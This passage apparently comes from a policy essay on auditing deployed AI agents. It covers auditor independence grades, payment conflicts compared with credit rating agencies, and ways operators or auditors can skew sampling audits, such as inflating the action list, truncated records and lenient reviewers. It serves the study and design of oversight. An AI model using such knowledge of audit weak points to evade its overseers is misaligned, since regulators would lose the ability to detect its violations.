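The paper also recommends that audit findings lapse automatically when an assumption behind them stops holding, for example after a material change to the system. An agent that receives a material update every two weeks would then find it almost impossible to keep a certificate, because two weeks allow only 840 reviews and the bet on the tolerable rate needs at least 997 clean reviews for renewal. The authority would have to limit how often the operator may make material changes, or pay for more reviews after each one.

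### Grading an auditor's independence

*Frontier AI Auditing* requires more independence at higher levels. The protocol in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* grades independence separately, from 0 to 3, on three scales. On the principal scale, self-review scores 0, a second team in the same organisation scores 1, an outside firm that the audited company hires and pays scores 2, and an auditor that a third party appoints and pays scores 3. The substrate scale measures how many components, such as the underlying model, the auditor's tools share with the agent. The evidence grade depends on who could have altered the records undetected. An audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three.

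If the operator in the running example hires an outside law firm, the audit scores 2 on principal. It scores 3 on substrate because human lawyers share no model with the agent. It scores 2 on evidence if the gateway signs each record and the auditor receives the nightly hash, but only 1 if the operator keeps ordinary logs. If a language model from the agent's own family replaced the lawyers, the substrate score and the overall audit score would both be 0.

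The paper estimates the effect with a model whose key values are assumptions. It considers four kinds of fault, including a suppressed warning and a rewritten log, and scores each audit arrangement by its lowest chance of finding and reporting any one kind. A regulator's own auditor who relies on ordinary provider logs scores 0% because she can't detect a rewritten log. An outside firm that uses the agent's own model family scores 8.9%, even with tamper-evident records. An in-house team with separate technology and well-secured records scores 51.6%, and an outside firm with the same technology and records scores 77.3%. If a third party appoints and pays that firm, the score rises to 85.9%.

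On these figures, an authority should secure the records before it addresses who pays the auditor. The large effect of records is well founded, since no auditor can find a change that left no trace. The small effect of payment is much less certain, because it depends on the assumption that an outside firm paid by the audited company reports 90% of the faults it finds, compared with 60% for an in-house team. If the firm reported only 30%, its score would fall from 77.3% to about 26%, half the in-house team's score.

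The grade for EU notified bodies depends on how they are appointed. The paper gives them a 3, but under Annex VII the provider applies to a notified body of its choice and normally pays its fees, which is a 2 by the paper's definition. For systems that the AI Office supervises, the Commission entrusts the assessment to a notified body, so the provider doesn't choose its auditor but still pays it directly.

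### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, argues that payment corrupts audits. He is responding to Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, who proposes that the government set safety standards and license independent organisations to verify them. Developers that join must hold a certificate from one of these organisations and in return get partial protection from liability. An organisation that fails to uphold the standards can lose its licence. According to Scholl, Freedman argues that these organisations can separate factual questions from the political decision about what to require. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a similar scheme in 2023.

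Scholl's main evidence is the behaviour of credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and if one agency refused to give the top rating, the bank went to a more lenient one. The agencies were government-approved, as Freedman's verifiers would be, but the penalties for bad ratings came about a decade later and never threatened the firms' survival. A strict agency would have lost its customers at once. Scholl expects AI verifiers to enforce the minimum the government defines and to compete on speed and cost. He adds that some buyers of AI would welcome a lenient verifier, because they don't bear all the damage the system might do.

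Brundage and colleagues also want private auditors, partly because they doubt that governments alone have the expertise and capacity. They accept that payment creates a risk, and their safeguards include public disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before staff move between auditors and AI companies. They also propose a body that audits the auditors and can revoke their accreditation. From level 3 upwards, they require that someone other than the audited company pay.

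Scholl's analogy is strong where an auditor has to form an opinion that nobody can test for years, such as how risky a loan package is. The verdicts in a sampling audit are easier to check. Suppose a lenient auditor hides six violations a month by calling them lawful, and the authority has a second lawyer reread a random 180 of each month's 1,800 verdicts. She has a 47% chance of reading at least one hidden violation in the first month and an 85% chance within three months. Trained lawyers often disagree, so a single wrong verdict could be honest, but a series of them in the operator's favour would be hard to explain, and the penalty could follow within months.

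Shopping for a lenient auditor is also easier to prevent. If the evidence against a tolerable rate has reached 60, the operator might dismiss the auditor and hire another, who would start again at 1. The authority can prevent this reset by keeping the running total itself and passing it to the new auditor.

Another remedy is to assign auditors at random, an idea people discussed for the rating agencies. Scholl objects that this would remove the competition that is supposed to make verifiers develop better tests. The objection matters for audits that search for unknown dangers, because their methods are immature. A sampling audit fixes its method in advance, so losing competition would do less harm, although competition might still produce better legal reviewers and screening programs.

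### What an auditor or operator can still influence

The random draw and the published thresholds leave the auditor little room to favour a client, but the choice of sampling frame, the list of actions from which the sample is drawn, leaves more. An operator can lower its measured violation rate by adding harmless entries to this list. At the intolerable rate, about 267 of the example agent's 66,667 daily actions are unlawful. If its software is changed to record every lawful action as four entries, the list grows to about 266,000 entries and the measured rate drops to about 1 in 1,000, although the agent behaves as before. An auditor who wants to keep the client might accept this change as a technical improvement. The authority should therefore define an action itself and treat any unexplained jump in the number of actions as a reason to look again.

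A frame can also be incomplete by accident, and securing the records won't reveal it. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* describes a verification company that read 3,413 public web addresses and had to exclude 82 because it might not have read them completely. For 74 of those, the reading had stopped at exactly the software's limit of about 8 megabytes. A digital signature on such a record is valid, but it covers only the part before the cut. Before sampling from each night's list, an auditor should compare the number of entries on it with the gateway's own count.

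The choice of reviewers can matter as much as the frame. If an auditor hired lawyers who recognise only half of all violations, an agent at the intolerable rate would appear to have a rate of 1 in 500. Wald's test would eventually renew about 73% of such agents, although the rule allows only 5%. To prevent this, the authority could assign reviewers from a common pool, or add cases it knows to be unlawful to each reviewer's daily work and count how many the reviewer recognises.

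Payment can also distort the audit in the opposite direction. An auditor paid per review profits from an inconclusive record, because the operator has to buy more reviews to settle it. A fixed fee for each term would remove this incentive but give her a reason to read faster. The authority could instead collect a levy from operators, pay the auditors by the hour and use the known unlawful cases to check the quality of their work.
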